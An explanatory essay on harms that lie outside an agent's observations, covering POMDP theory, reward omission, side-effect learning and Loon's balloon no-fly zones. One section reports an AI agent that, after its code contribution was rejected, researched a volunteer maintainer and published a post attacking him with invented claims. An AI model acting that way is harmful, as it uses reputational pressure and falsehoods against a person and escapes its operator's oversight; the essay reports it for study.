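# Consequences an agent's sensors cannot represent, and how to bound its actions anyway

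## What it means for a consequence to lie outside an agent's observations

An automated agent takes in information about the world and chooses its own actions in response. Examples include a self-steering balloon, a delivery robot and a program that answers a company's e-mail. The people who build such agents mostly specify what they want by assigning numbers to outcomes, and the agent then searches for actions that score well. But an action can have an effect that lies outside the agent's observations, meaning that the agent's inputs are the same as they would have been without that effect. For example, a balloon may drift over a border and cause the government below to lodge a protest, or an e-mail program may write a sentence that a court later reads as a promise. Someone still has to limit the agent's actions when they can cause harm of this kind.

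### The vocabulary, with a balloon as the example

Most research on such agents uses a model called the Markov decision process. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives a standard account. The *state* is the condition of the world at one moment. An *action* changes the state, with some probability for each possible result. A *reward* is a number assigned to taking a given action in a given state, and a *policy* is the rule that picks the action. A good policy collects a large total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less. In the simplest version the agent sees the whole state, but in the partially observable version it receives only *observations*, whose probabilities depend on the action it took and the resulting state. The *observation space* is the set of all inputs an agent can receive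 about the world.

An *unrepresented consequence* is an effect of an agent's action that no variable in its observations or its model of the world stands for. Suppose a controller for a high-altitude balloon observes the wind, the battery's charge and the balloon's distance from the spot where its operators want it. It can make the balloon rise, sink or hold its height, and changing height lets the balloon catch a different wind. It earns reward for staying near the spot and loses a little for draining the battery. (The real controller in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* uses similar cues, including wind speed and solar elevation.) Which country the balloon is over may matter more to the operators' government than anything else, but the controller's observations neither include this nor depend on it. A protest from that country would be an unrepresented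 consequence.

### Hidden, unvalued, or missing altogether

When people say that an agent "doesn't know" about a harm, they could mean any of three different situations, and a fix that works for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes an agent can infer a hidden fact by keeping a *belief state*, a probability for every possible state, and updating it after each action and observation. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move goes the intended way nine times in ten. An agent that starts with equal belief in the three plain squares, moves east twice and never sees the goal ends up 73.6% confident that it is on the last square. An agent flying a balloon could infer a slow gas leak the same way, from how the balloon sinks. But the method assigns probability only to states listed in advance, and it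 assumes a complete and correct model of how the world moves between them.

In other cases the agent observes the fact, but its reward does not depend on it. Suppose a robot scratches the furniture while pushing a box across a room. Its camera registers the scratch, but its score does not change. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) has the best-known version, with a vase in the robot's path, and argues that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to the rest. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a small test environment with a pushable box. Penalizing the scratch is at least an easy repair to state, but *Concrete Problems* doubts that anyone can do this for every possible disruption.

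The hardest case is when the agent has no variable for the relevant fact at all. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) gives a medical example. An agent prescribes a drug, and a senior pharmacologist objects that the patient carries a newly discovered genetic trait that makes the drug harmful. The agent could not have raised its probability for the trait, because the trait was not among the things it considered possible. Formally, the world has a full set of variables, the agent is aware of a subset, and its experience omits the rest. The agent in the paper recovers because an expert corrects it, and this expert is assumed to have full knowledge of the problem, cooperate and never err. The agent also still receives the true reward, so bad outcomes at least register as bad.

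Receiving a signal when something goes wrong matters more to an agent than sharp perception does. Ameloot (2016), in *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability*, studied agents that see only a few features of each state but receive an alarm when something goes wrong. The learning rule starts by permitting every pairing of feature and action, then removes any pairing that leads to an alarm or a dead end. Ameloot proved that if a reliably safe way of acting exists from a given start, the rule never removes it. The language-based agents in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) likewise have to work out what is dangerous from a one-bit signal. Both results depend on the signal reaching the agent. A government's protest about a balloon goes to a foreign ministry, not to the agent steering the balloon.

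### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose there are two worlds. In one, the country beyond a certain line does not care about balloons. In the other it cares a great deal. Suppose also that for any sequence of actions the balloon might take, both worlds produce the same observations with the same probabilities, and the reward the balloon receives counts as one of those observations. Then:

1. The first observation has the same probabilities in both worlds.
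2. The policy picks actions from observations, so the first action has the same probabilities too.
3. The same action after the same history yields the same probabilities for the next observation, and this repeats at every later step.
4. Any complete record of the flight is therefore equally likely in both worlds, and evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses leaves the odds between them exactly where they started.

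So the balloon behaves the same way in both worlds, and it can't learn which one it is in, however long it flies. More computing power doesn't help, because nothing in the data distinguishes the two worlds.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact definition for a setting where a reward always exists but a "monitor" determines whether the agent sees it. Two worlds that differ only in their rewards are indistinguishable when every trajectory, of any length and under any policy, has the same probability in both. If no other world is indistinguishable from the agent's own, the agent can eventually find the best policy. If even one reward is never observable, the problem is *unsolvable*, meaning that the agent is not guaranteed to converge on the best policy. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes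 (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) describes the extreme case, a *hopeless* problem, in which any policy might be optimal, as when the agent never sees any reward. In the related theory of partial monitoring, a game is also called *hopeless* if the learner's worst-case shortfall keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds (*An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring*, 2012).

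*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives a lower bound on an agent's worst-case shortfall when the reward it observes can differ from the true reward, which ranges from 0 to 1. For every world, the paper constructs a mirror world in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the distortion changes to match, so that the agent observes the same thing in both. Over *t* steps, the true rewards a policy earns in the two worlds must add up to *t*, so earning more in one means earning less in the other. Every policy therefore has a worst-case shortfall at least half as large as that of the worst available policy. The proof allows any distortion, which is a very pessimistic premise, and the paper itself calls the result unsurprising. Its proposed solution is for designers to guarantee something about the rewards, for instance that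 they are accurate in certain states such as the laboratory.

The corrupted-reward setting describes the balloon better than the monitored process does. In a monitored process, a hidden reward arrives as a blank, so the agent can tell that something is missing and play safe. Kazemipour and colleagues' agent does this by assuming the worst about every reward it has tried to observe but never has. In their example, the agent chooses among three doors. The first leads to a snake, the second to gold, and the third to either a snake or a treasure, but the agent can never observe which. After enough attempts, it rules out the third door. When a balloon crosses a border, the agent flying it receives a normal reward for a good position, with no sign that anything is missing.

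### A worked example, and who can hold the probability

Suppose crossing the line gains the balloon 1 unit in both worlds, because the wind is better on the far side, and staying put gains nothing. In the world with the touchy neighbour, crossing also causes a loss of 100 units, which the balloon never detects. If that world has probability *p*, the expected value of crossing is 1 − 100*p*, which is negative when *p* exceeds 1%.

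If *p* is 2% and the balloon crosses a thousand times, each time with the same gain and the same possible cost, its log shows a gain of 1,000 in either world. The expected true result is a loss of 1,000, and in the bad world the actual result is a loss of 99,000. An operator can't treat a clean log as proof that crossing is safe, because the log would be equally clean either way. Asking somebody which world this is and getting a reliable answer raises the expected value of a single decision from 0 (never cross) to 0.98 (cross when told it is harmless).

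The balloon's experience never changes the value of *p* that its designers start with, so someone with another source of information has to supply it. If the balloon has no variable for the neighbour's attitude, it can't even store *p*. A lawyer who has read the overflight agreements, a diplomat who knows the government in question, or an operator who remembers last year's complaint can estimate *p* and turn it into something the agent can use, such as a forbidden zone or a penalty for crossing. An agent that has a map, or that learned from a lot of text about airspace, may well have a sensible estimate itself. In that case it has other people's knowledge through the map or the text, and its information is no longer the same in the two worlds.

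Agents can sometimes estimate consequences they cannot observe. Mohammedalamen and Bowling built a simulated plant-watering robot that estimates the rewards it cannot see from those it can, and agents of this kind did nearly as well as possible in some problems that count as formally unsolvable. In other cases, the agent applied its estimate where it didn't fit and behaved badly. To address this, Mohammedalamen and Bowling train many reward estimates and have the policy plan for the worst few, which makes the agent careful in unfamiliar situations. This helps only when the dangerous situation looks unfamiliar. The air looks the same on both sides of a border, so an agent that generalizes from ten thousand kilometres of harmless flight will conclude with some confidence that the next kilometre is harmless.

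### Why omitted stakes tend to suffer

An agent with no variable for some harm often causes that harm more frequently than it would by chance.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person and a robot. The person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The robot's objective, the *proxy*, includes only *J* of them, with *J* smaller than *L*. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so once those are fully used, increasing one attribute means decreasing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase one in the proxy, and score higher.

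Ending at the floor is not necessarily a disaster, as the paper notes, because the outcome depends on how low the floor is. The paper's second theorem covers every proxy that omits an attribute. For any level of overall utility, however dreadful, complete optimization of the proxy eventually takes the person to that level or below it if the omitted attribute's floor is low enough. This holds exactly when, for every standard of "tolerable", the set of states that are both feasible and at least tolerable is closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. This would typically be true because of diminishing returns.

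Their example is a recommendation system whose true utility is the sum of four attributes, advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four may total at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy, since those are easier to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts effort toward the proxy, true utility rises to 20, where all four attributes are at 5, so a check at that point would show improvement. After that, true utility falls. At the proxy's maximum, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each, the other two are at zero, and the total is 14.1, lower than at the start.

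In the balloon example, the omitted attribute is good relations with the neighbours, and the shared budget is the set of routes the wind allows. Going around the border takes time away from the target, so a better optimizer crosses the border more often. If no useful wind crosses it, there is no trade-off and relations are not harmed. The theorem also describes optimization pushed to its limit, and real systems often stop well short of that. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) separates cases in which hard optimization of a proxy drives the real goal to its minimum from benign ones in which the goal still reaches its maximum. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) finds that a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe unless its proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about what people want, but that an agent whose capability is limited tightly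 enough can do useful work with a crude proxy. On that evidence, it is fair to assume by default that a strong optimizer facing a real trade-off will tend to harm what its objective omits, but too pessimistic to assume the same of a weak one.

Designers may not be able to solve this by mentioning everything in the reward. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) expects rewards to leave things out, as commercial contracts do, because completeness is impossible or costs too much. *Law Informs Code* (2022) holds that some relevant goals will always be missing. Even a full list may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) considers proxies that include every attribute people care about but weigh them wrongly, for example scoring *a* + 2*b* where people value 2*a* + *b*. Such a proxy can still lead the agent to the worst of the efficient outcomes. Adding "diplomatic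 relations" to the balloon's reward therefore helps only if its weight is about right.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two solutions. In the first, the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was, so that a suitably built proxy rises only when true utility rises. They concede that this is hard to do when the set of attributes is large and unknown. In the second, a person keeps revising the proxy as the world changes, which works provided the robot moves slowly and wastes nothing. Both solutions require someone to know the state of the unmentioned attributes, and in the second the person must be able to observe them.

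### Why diplomatic, legal and reputational stakes are so hard to sense

A scratched table differs physically from an unscratched one, so a good enough camera will detect the difference. Two balloon flights can be physically identical but differ in legality, because the rules require a permit and an official signed one for the first flight but let the permit for the second lapse. Reputation is even harder to observe because it consists of what other people believe. A flight's effect on it depends on whether anyone noticed the balloon, who they think sent it, and what they think it was for. The same flight might pass without comment in a quiet month and cause an uproar in the week after a spying scandal.

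Timing makes this worse. A lawsuit or a formal protest comes days or years after the flight, and it goes to the operator's legal department or government. The agent's record of the flight ends with a good score, and unless somebody amends it, any later training on that record will reinforce the behaviour that caused the complaint.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, a 2026 paper on insuring the actions of AI agents, is one of the few works to give legal stakes a formal place. It divides the state of the world into an internal part and an external part, which includes ledgers, databases, legal commitments and communications with third parties. An action has side effects if it changes the probabilities for one of these external items, compared with doing nothing, and the agent cannot undo the change freely, instantly and on its own.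 A contract designates the external items, so legal commitments count among an agent's stakes only if the people who drafted the contract included them.

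## Finding the missing stakes and making some of them visible

Nothing in the agent's own data will reveal a stake of this kind, so people have to look for it, preferably before the agent starts work. They can go through the agent's actions one at a time:

1. List everything the action could change, including records, contracts and other people's opinions.
2. For each change, name who could object and on what ground, such as a law, a contract, a custom or an injury.
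3. Suppose that this person does object. Check whether anything the agent receives would differ, and whether the difference would come before the action, soon after it or much later.
4. Choose a remedy. If some source of information separates the objectionable cases from the harmless ones in advance, add it as an input. If people can tell the agent afterwards which actions were wrong, and a few mistakes are tolerable, collect feedback. Otherwise impose a limit.

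For the balloon, the list includes crossing a border, because the government below could object that nobody asked its permission, and the controller would receive no sign of the objection. A map and a table of current overflight permits would separate many of the bad crossings from the harmless ones, so the operators should add both, along with a rule or penalty that uses them. They also need a limit on the balloon's actions, because no data feed reports how easily a government will take offense in a given month.

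It helps to have people with different jobs do step 2, such as a lawyer, a press officer and whoever answers complaints, because engineers who start from the sensors will tend to list what the sensors pick up. The list will still be incomplete. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that sucked up the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. This problem came to light only after the product reached Asia, so operators should review the list whenever an agent moves to a new place or a new group of users.

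### Which properties of a side effect matter

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify negative side effects by seven properties. The right-hand column below adds how each one bears on the choice of remedy.

| Property | Possible values | Bearing on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Whether the agent may learn from mistakes |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Whether repair can replace prevention |
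| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable during the task | Whether someone must trade the task against the harm |
| Frequency | Common or rare | How soon feedback will turn it up |
| Stochasticity | Certain or merely probable under given conditions | How many examples learning takes |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | Whether the agent can learn to avoid it at all |
| Exclusivity | Stops the task or leaves it unaffected | Whether anyone notices without looking |

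Designers should usually address the most severe consequences first. A self-driving car that misses a construction worker's hand signals needs a redesign and extensive testing before it goes back on the road. A car that splashes pedestrians is a nuisance, but few companies would withdraw it for that, so it can learn to avoid splashing them while in use.

An agent may be able to learn to avoid a harm by observing only the conditions that trigger it, if somebody else supplies the feedback. For example, a balloon can learn to stay out of a country without ever detecting a protest, provided it can tell where the country is. An agent that has to recognize harm unaided needs much broader knowledge of the world.

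Whether the agent can avoid a side effect determines whether there is a trade-off to settle. If every route has puddles, the car must splash someone, slow down or stay at home, and only its users can say how much delay they would accept.

Diplomatic, legal and reputational harms can be severe and hard to reverse, but they tend to be rare and seldom stop the agent from finishing its task. An operator who waits for feedback may therefore see no example for a long time, and the first one may do serious damage.

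### Learning from feedback

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) presents a method for an agent that starts with no knowledge of its side effects. The agent collects feedback on which actions cause harm, fits a model that predicts the penalty in situations it hasn't tried, and then plans again with the predicted penalties included.

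A person can give the agent feedback by assigning exact penalties to situations the agent picks at random, which is informative but hard to do accurately. Approving or rejecting actions is easier, and the person can do it strictly (rejecting anything harmful) or leniently (rejecting only severe harm). A supervisor can also correct the agent when it goes wrong, or demonstrate the whole task a few times so that the agent treats its departures from the demonstrations as harmful. The agent can also explore in a simulator that scores harm, although someone still has to write the scores.

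The planner first finds the best expected task reward, and then it may give up a fixed amount of that reward, the *slack* δ, to reduce side effects. In each state it keeps only the actions whose expected task reward falls short of the best by at most (1 − γ)δ, where γ is the factor by which rewards shrink at each step into the future. A shortfall of that size at every step adds up to δ after discounting. From the remaining actions, the planner chooses those with the lowest expected side-effect penalty.

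The designers find the necessary slack by solving the task once normally and once with every harmful action switched off. Suppose the shortest route for pushing a box takes 20 steps and dirties a rug, and the shortest route that avoids the rug takes 22. Ignoring discounting, the slack has to be 2. If every route crosses the rug, no amount of slack will avoid the harm, and the user has to choose how much to allow.

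This ordering suits only minor harms, because the planner will not exceed its slack to avoid a penalty, however large. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical.

They tested it in two simulated worlds, each with five layouts on a 15-by-15 grid. In one, a robot pushes a box to a goal as fast as it can, and pushing it over certain surfaces incurs a side-effect penalty of 5 or 10. In the other, a car drives with a cost of 1 per move at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle incurs a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. Corrections needed the fewest samples. Random queries and strict approval reduced the harm considerably with 500 samples. Demonstrations were less reliable, even in larger numbers, because they contain no information about places the demonstrator never visited. Where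 the harm was avoidable, a slack of at most 15% of the task's expected cost was typically enough to avoid it altogether.

That is a small sacrifice, but the tests favored the method. The harm always followed immediately from a single action, and Saisubramanian and colleagues leave supervisors who make mistakes to future work. A complaint that arrives a month after the flight doesn't fit this scheme, nor does one about ten flights that look like spying only when taken together.

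### What happens when the telling feature is missing

The agent also needs features that distinguish harmful situations from harmless ones. Saisubramanian and colleagues repeated both tests without those features. The robot could register whether it was pushing the box but not what surface it was on, and the car could register its speed but not puddles or pedestrians. The agent learned less well in both tests because it could receive contradictory feedback about situations it couldn't tell apart.

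Suppose a fifth of the robot's pushes in the training data cross a rug and carry a penalty of 10 each, while the rest carry no penalty. A model whose only feature is "pushing" will predict the average penalty, 2, for every push. A route that avoids the rug then looks no better per step than one that crosses it, so the robot takes whichever is shorter. More feedback would not help, because it would only make the estimate of 2 more precise.

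The car fails differently because its model attaches the penalty to high speed in general. The car may use up its slack by slowing down on dry, empty roads and still splash somebody later. A balloon with no map would have the same problem if its operators penalized it for every border crossing. It might learn to avoid a wind or altitude that happened to be common on those flights, and lose good positions without becoming any safer. So before collecting feedback, the operators should take a few harmful cases and a few harmless ones and check that the agent's inputs differ between them.

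### Changing the surroundings instead

Sometimes it is easier to change an agent's environment than to change the agent. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this *environment shaping*. A human designer watches sample runs, estimates the harm, and picks the modification with the largest reduction in harm minus its cost. The agent then plans again in the modified environment. The designer undoes the change if the agent can no longer do its task within the slack or if the harm has not fallen.

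In a box-pushing test, the designer could choose from 24 modifications, such as moving a vase or covering the rug with a protective sheet. After watching at most five runs, the designer found a modification that eliminated the harm without making the robot worse at its task. Learning from feedback failed in the same test, partly because the robot lacked the relevant features and partly because it had no slack to perform its task less well. In a driving test with potholes, the designer could fill them or lower the speed limit. Considering every modification eliminated the harm after ten observed runs, while considering only four just reduced it.

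The advantage here is that the agent needs no new variable. For example, two governments can sign an overflight agreement that makes it harmless for a balloon to cross their border. But the designer needs to know what the harm is and have enough control over the surroundings to prevent it. Permanent changes can also interfere with other tasks or agents.

### Effects on what people believe

Reputational harm is one case of a wider problem. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) describes changes to what people know or believe that an agent's objective did not call for. An agent can create a false belief, or leave someone ignorant by moving an object without telling them. It can also do harm by creating a true belief, for instance by giving away a surprise party.

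In one experiment, a robot prepares a meal in a simulated kitchen where the floor is wet. A person who comes in afterwards can't see the water but can see a warning sign in the middle of the room. If the robot takes the shortest route, it knocks the sign over. The floor is no wetter than before, but the person now assumes it is dry, slips and loses 10 points.

Klassen and colleagues prevented this by giving the robot an extra reward when it finishes, in proportion to how well the person can expect to do from then on, given what that person has observed. The robot then went around the sign, which lost it 2 points. They also tried a version that valued the person's welfare but assumed the person could see everything. That robot knocked the sign over, because someone who can see the water doesn't need a sign.

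The experiment was a very easy case. The researchers wrote out by hand how the person might behave, and the extra reward counts a false belief only if it leads that person to a worse result. An agent that publishes on the internet has readers nobody can list, and they may believe something damaging about a third person without losing anything themselves. The agent's operators have to consider that third person at step 2.

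### A wrong answer about air fares

In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages, because its website chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about these fares after a grandmother's death in November 2022. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out requests after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a refund within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a settlement.

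The action to list is the chatbot's statement about refunds, and its effect is that a customer spends money relying on it. The customer could object on the ground of negligent misrepresentation. The Civil Resolution Tribunal explained that the customer must then show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss. A lawyer could have listed all this before the chatbot went live.

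At step 3, a satisfied customer looks much the same whether the answer was right or wrong. The customer objected later, through a refund form and e-mails to the airline's staff. About three months after the conversation, the representative wrote that Air Canada had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

The obvious remedy here is an added input, because the correct rule was on the airline's own website. Air Canada could have compared every answer about refunds with the current policy before the customer saw it. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, so the decision doesn't show whether the chatbot already had access to the policy. Environment shaping would also have worked, because the chatbot's answer would have been true if the airline had accepted claims for 90 days after purchase.

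The link to the right page did not protect Air Canada. The tribunal saw no reason for customers to check one part of a website against another, and it rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A policy page would help an automated checker catch the false sentence, but the page does not show that the company is liable for such sentences, so someone who knows the law has to decide how much checking is worth paying for.

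### An attack on a volunteer

In February 2026 an agent going by MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he did so because the project required a human in the loop for new code and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners.

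The agent then wrote a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. By his account, it searched for personal information about him, speculated that he felt threatened, and presented invented details as fact. Willison (2026) independently describes the agent replying to the closure with a link to the post.

This agent did have some representation of the stake. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), its log of the episode, lists "Made it a permanent public record" among the things it had done, and records as a lesson learned that research into a person's history is "weaponizable". Telling such an agent that posts can damage reputations would add nothing, since it was using that damage to apply pressure. It lacked an effective reason not to do so, which makes this case closer to the robot whose camera registers the scratch than to the balloon.

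An extra input, matplotlib's policy, might still have prevented the quarrel. If the agent had read the policy first and followed it, it would not have made the submission that was rejected. According to the blogger DeepakNess, the agent later apologized and promised to read projects' policies before contributing.

How far the agent acted alone is uncertain. Its operator, who came forward anonymously, denied ordering the post or reviewing it before publication. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted autonomously, 20% that the operator directed it and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. Activity records make the first explanation more likely, since the post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity at regular intervals, day and night. The answer matters less than it may seem for deciding what to limit, because in all three cases nobody who would have stopped the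 post reviewed it first.

Feedback reached the agent too late. After the negative reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional", but by then the post was affecting what people believed. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its post. The news site Ars Technica then ran an article about the affair that included AI-fabricated quotations from him, and later admitted they were fabricated. In a passage that jmason.ie (2026) reproduces, Shambaugh expected a person who searched for his name to be confused but hoped they would ask him or look up the original discussion, and he was less sure what another AI agent would make of it.

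The harm was serious for one person, hard to reverse, rare and easy to avoid, which suggests using a fixed limit rather than relying on learning. Requiring the operator's approval for any post about a named person would have interfered very little with this agent's job of fixing bugs in scientific software. The operator had instead encouraged the agent to act without asking, usually answering its reports of comments on its work with "you respond, dont ask me".

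## Drawing a boundary on the map

When the harm an agent can do depends on where it is, its operators can limit that harm with a *geofence*, a boundary on a map that a vehicle must stay inside or outside. Once someone has drawn the boundary, the vehicle only needs to know where it is and where the boundary is. A geofence doesn't help with harm that doesn't depend on location, such as a false promise in an e-mail. Preventing that kind of harm requires limits on other kinds of action.

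The balloon in the earlier examples has a real counterpart. Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, flew balloons about twice as high as passenger planes to bring mobile internet to places such as Peru and Kenya. It closed in 2021, and its staff published much of what they had learned. The *Loon Library*, their technical history, explains how they steered balloons away from countries that had not agreed to receive them.

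### A controller with no borders in its inputs

A Loon balloon normally steered only by changing height, pumping air in to sink and releasing it to rise. For years, a program called StationSeeker chose the height using rules that engineers had written by hand. Loon and Google then used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to do the job. The network practised in a simulator and gradually came to favour the choices that earned more reward.

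*Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes the main test. Over 39 days above the equatorial Pacific, a network called Perciatelli44 steered a group of balloons for a total of nearly 3,000 flight hours. The goal was to keep them within 50 km of a fixed point. Loon chose a region where StationSeeker performed very well, but the network kept balloons in range more often and used less power. StationSeeker tended to head straight for the point, fly past it and turn back, while the network approached more slowly and mostly let the balloons drift within that radius.

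These results cover only range and power use, not borders. According to Loon, the *Nature* paper on the project covered only simple station-keeping, while the controllers in daily use also avoided bad weather and restricted areas.

*High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists the inputs to the version of Perciatelli44 that Google released to the public. The network receives the estimated wind at a set of heights the balloon can reach, along with the balloon's own state: its distance from the station along two horizontal axes, the air pressure at its height, the amount of air it holds as ballast, its temperature, its battery energy, its volume and its internal pressure. The simulator also supplies a measure of uncertainty about the wind (*The Balloon Learning Environment*, Greaves and Castro, 2022). The full input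 is a list of 1,099 numbers, and the network chooses between going up, going down and staying at the same height (*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). None of the inputs described in these papers represents a border, a country or a permission.

The network receives the balloon's position only relative to the station, so its inputs are the same for a station in mid-ocean and one beside a hostile border if the winds and the balloon's condition match. The reward doesn't distinguish these cases either. It counts the time a balloon spends inside the 50 km circle, falls off exponentially outside it, and includes a term for safe use of power. The simulator has a safety layer, but the Balloon Learning Environment documentation lists only physical dangers for it to prevent: an empty battery, flying too low, and gas pressure that is too high or too low.

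A controller that aims at a station deep inside a friendly country still needs a boundary, because its balloon may spend most of the time away from the station. In 10,000 simulated two-day flights run by Pasetsky and colleagues, Perciatelli44 kept the balloon within 50 km of its station only 32% of the time. Their own controller, which plans the balloon's path 12 hours ahead and revises the plan every 72 minutes, managed 39%.

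### From permissions to regions on a map

Loon could not keep its balloons out of every foreign country. A typical flight passed over 15 countries and crossed borders more than 200 times. No existing aviation rules fitted a large fleet of self-steering balloons, so Loon negotiated with each country separately and recorded in a letter of agreement what the balloons could do there. How long this took varied widely, and approval depended heavily on individual officials who supported the idea.

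Some of the conditions had nothing to do with the flight itself. For example, Loon had to renew or update agreements it had obtained for research flights before it could offer a commercial service. A balloon following the same path could therefore need a new agreement because its flight was now commercial.

When Google announced the project, Brookings' *Can Google Fly Its Internet Balloons Wherever It Wants?* predicted that balloons that could control only their height would eventually drift into the airspace of countries that didn't want them. Round-the-world balloonists had faced the same problem in the 1990s, and China's permission was critical to the first successful nonstop flight in 1999.

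Loon's staff kept a table of every area with flight or landing restrictions. Engineers could view it on a screen, and the navigation software could read it. The no-fly regions came in two grades, normal and severe. They included countries where Loon had no general permission to fly and airspace set aside for special uses. Some were forbidden outright, while flying through others only made extra work for Loon's engineers and local air traffic controllers. One map from daily operations marks Cuba, Venezuela, Europe, Asia, and North and East Africa as no-fly zones, along with smaller areas in countries such as Australia and the United States.

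This table represents the diplomatic stakes to the system only as regions and grades of severity, which can't convey why a government objects or whether it would overlook a brief visit. The software also can't detect that a country is missing from the table, so if the person responsible forgets one, every balloon will treat that country as open.

### Steering around the regions

A program called Cartographer turned the table into routes. It worked as follows:

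1. It divided the globe into small cells. For every cell and a range of heights, it used the wind forecast to simulate a balloon drifting for six hours, and recorded where the balloon could end up and how likely each result was.
2. It gave the target a value of zero days and every cell in a no-fly zone a starting value of 100 days.
3. It worked backwards from the end of the forecast. The value of each cell was the shortest time to the target, found by adding the time for the next leg to the value of the cell where that leg ended.
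4. A balloon's steering controller then compared the cells around it and looked for an available wind that led towards lower values.

Forecasts reached only 10 to 16 days ahead, while a trip to Kenya often took more than a month, so Cartographer filled in the rest using travel times calculated from over 30 years of past winds. It built new maps every 12 hours, when a new forecast arrived.

The value of 100 days spreads from the forbidden region to any cell where the wind could trap a balloon and carry it in. Suppose a balloon can catch either of two winds. The low wind will probably take it to a cell 3 days from the target, but with probability *p* will take it into a no-fly zone. The high wind is certain to take it to a cell 8 days from the target. Both legs last six hours, so the comparison can ignore that time. If the software averages the possible results, the low wind scores 3(1 − *p*)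 + 100*p*, or 3 + 97*p* days. At a 10% chance of entry this is 12.7 days, so the balloon takes the high wind. If the chance is only 2%, the score falls to 4.9 days and the balloon takes the low wind.

In this example the balloon accepts any risk of entry below about 5%. If the alternative to the low wind were a 30-day trip around the globe, which balloons blown away from South America sometimes had to make, it would accept up to 28%. The 100 days therefore act as a penalty for entering the zone, much like the impact penalties that researchers subtract from an agent's reward, and a balloon will still risk entry if the detour is long enough. Loon needed another method for cases where the risk was too high however long the detour.

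### Taking over when an entry becomes likely

Another program, Oracle, regularly estimated each balloon's chance of entering a no-fly zone. When a balloon was unexpectedly heading for one, the fleet-management software switched it from its normal controller to one called AwayNoFly. AwayNoFly had its own map, which had no destination and served only to lead balloons away from all no-fly zones. The controller steered the balloon to a place where the forecast chance of entering a zone after 12 hours was below 10%. The balloon then returned to its usual work. The software that assigned tasks also rejected any whose chance of leading a balloon into a no-fly zone was above a set limit.

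A limit of 10% is not especially strict. Ten balloons released at just under 10% would make nearly one entry between them on average if nobody intervened again. The right limit depends on how bad an entry would be compared with continuing the diversion. If continuing would remove the risk, a 10% limit makes sense when an entry is about ten times as bad as the extra diversion. In the earlier example of a touchy neighbour, the limit would be 1%.

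Loon used software rather than people to monitor the balloons, because it believed people have short attention spans and are bad at spotting rare problems in large amounts of data. If a balloon's path led towards restricted airspace, the software alerted the flight engineers on duty, and one of them took charge of the problem.

Loon says it had an excellent record of avoiding no-fly zones, but that drawing the zones did not guarantee balloons would stay out of them, because wind forecasts are poor. The several layers offered less protection than their number suggests, because the route maps, the entry forecasts and the escape controller all depended on predicting the wind, and a bad enough forecast could make them all fail at once.

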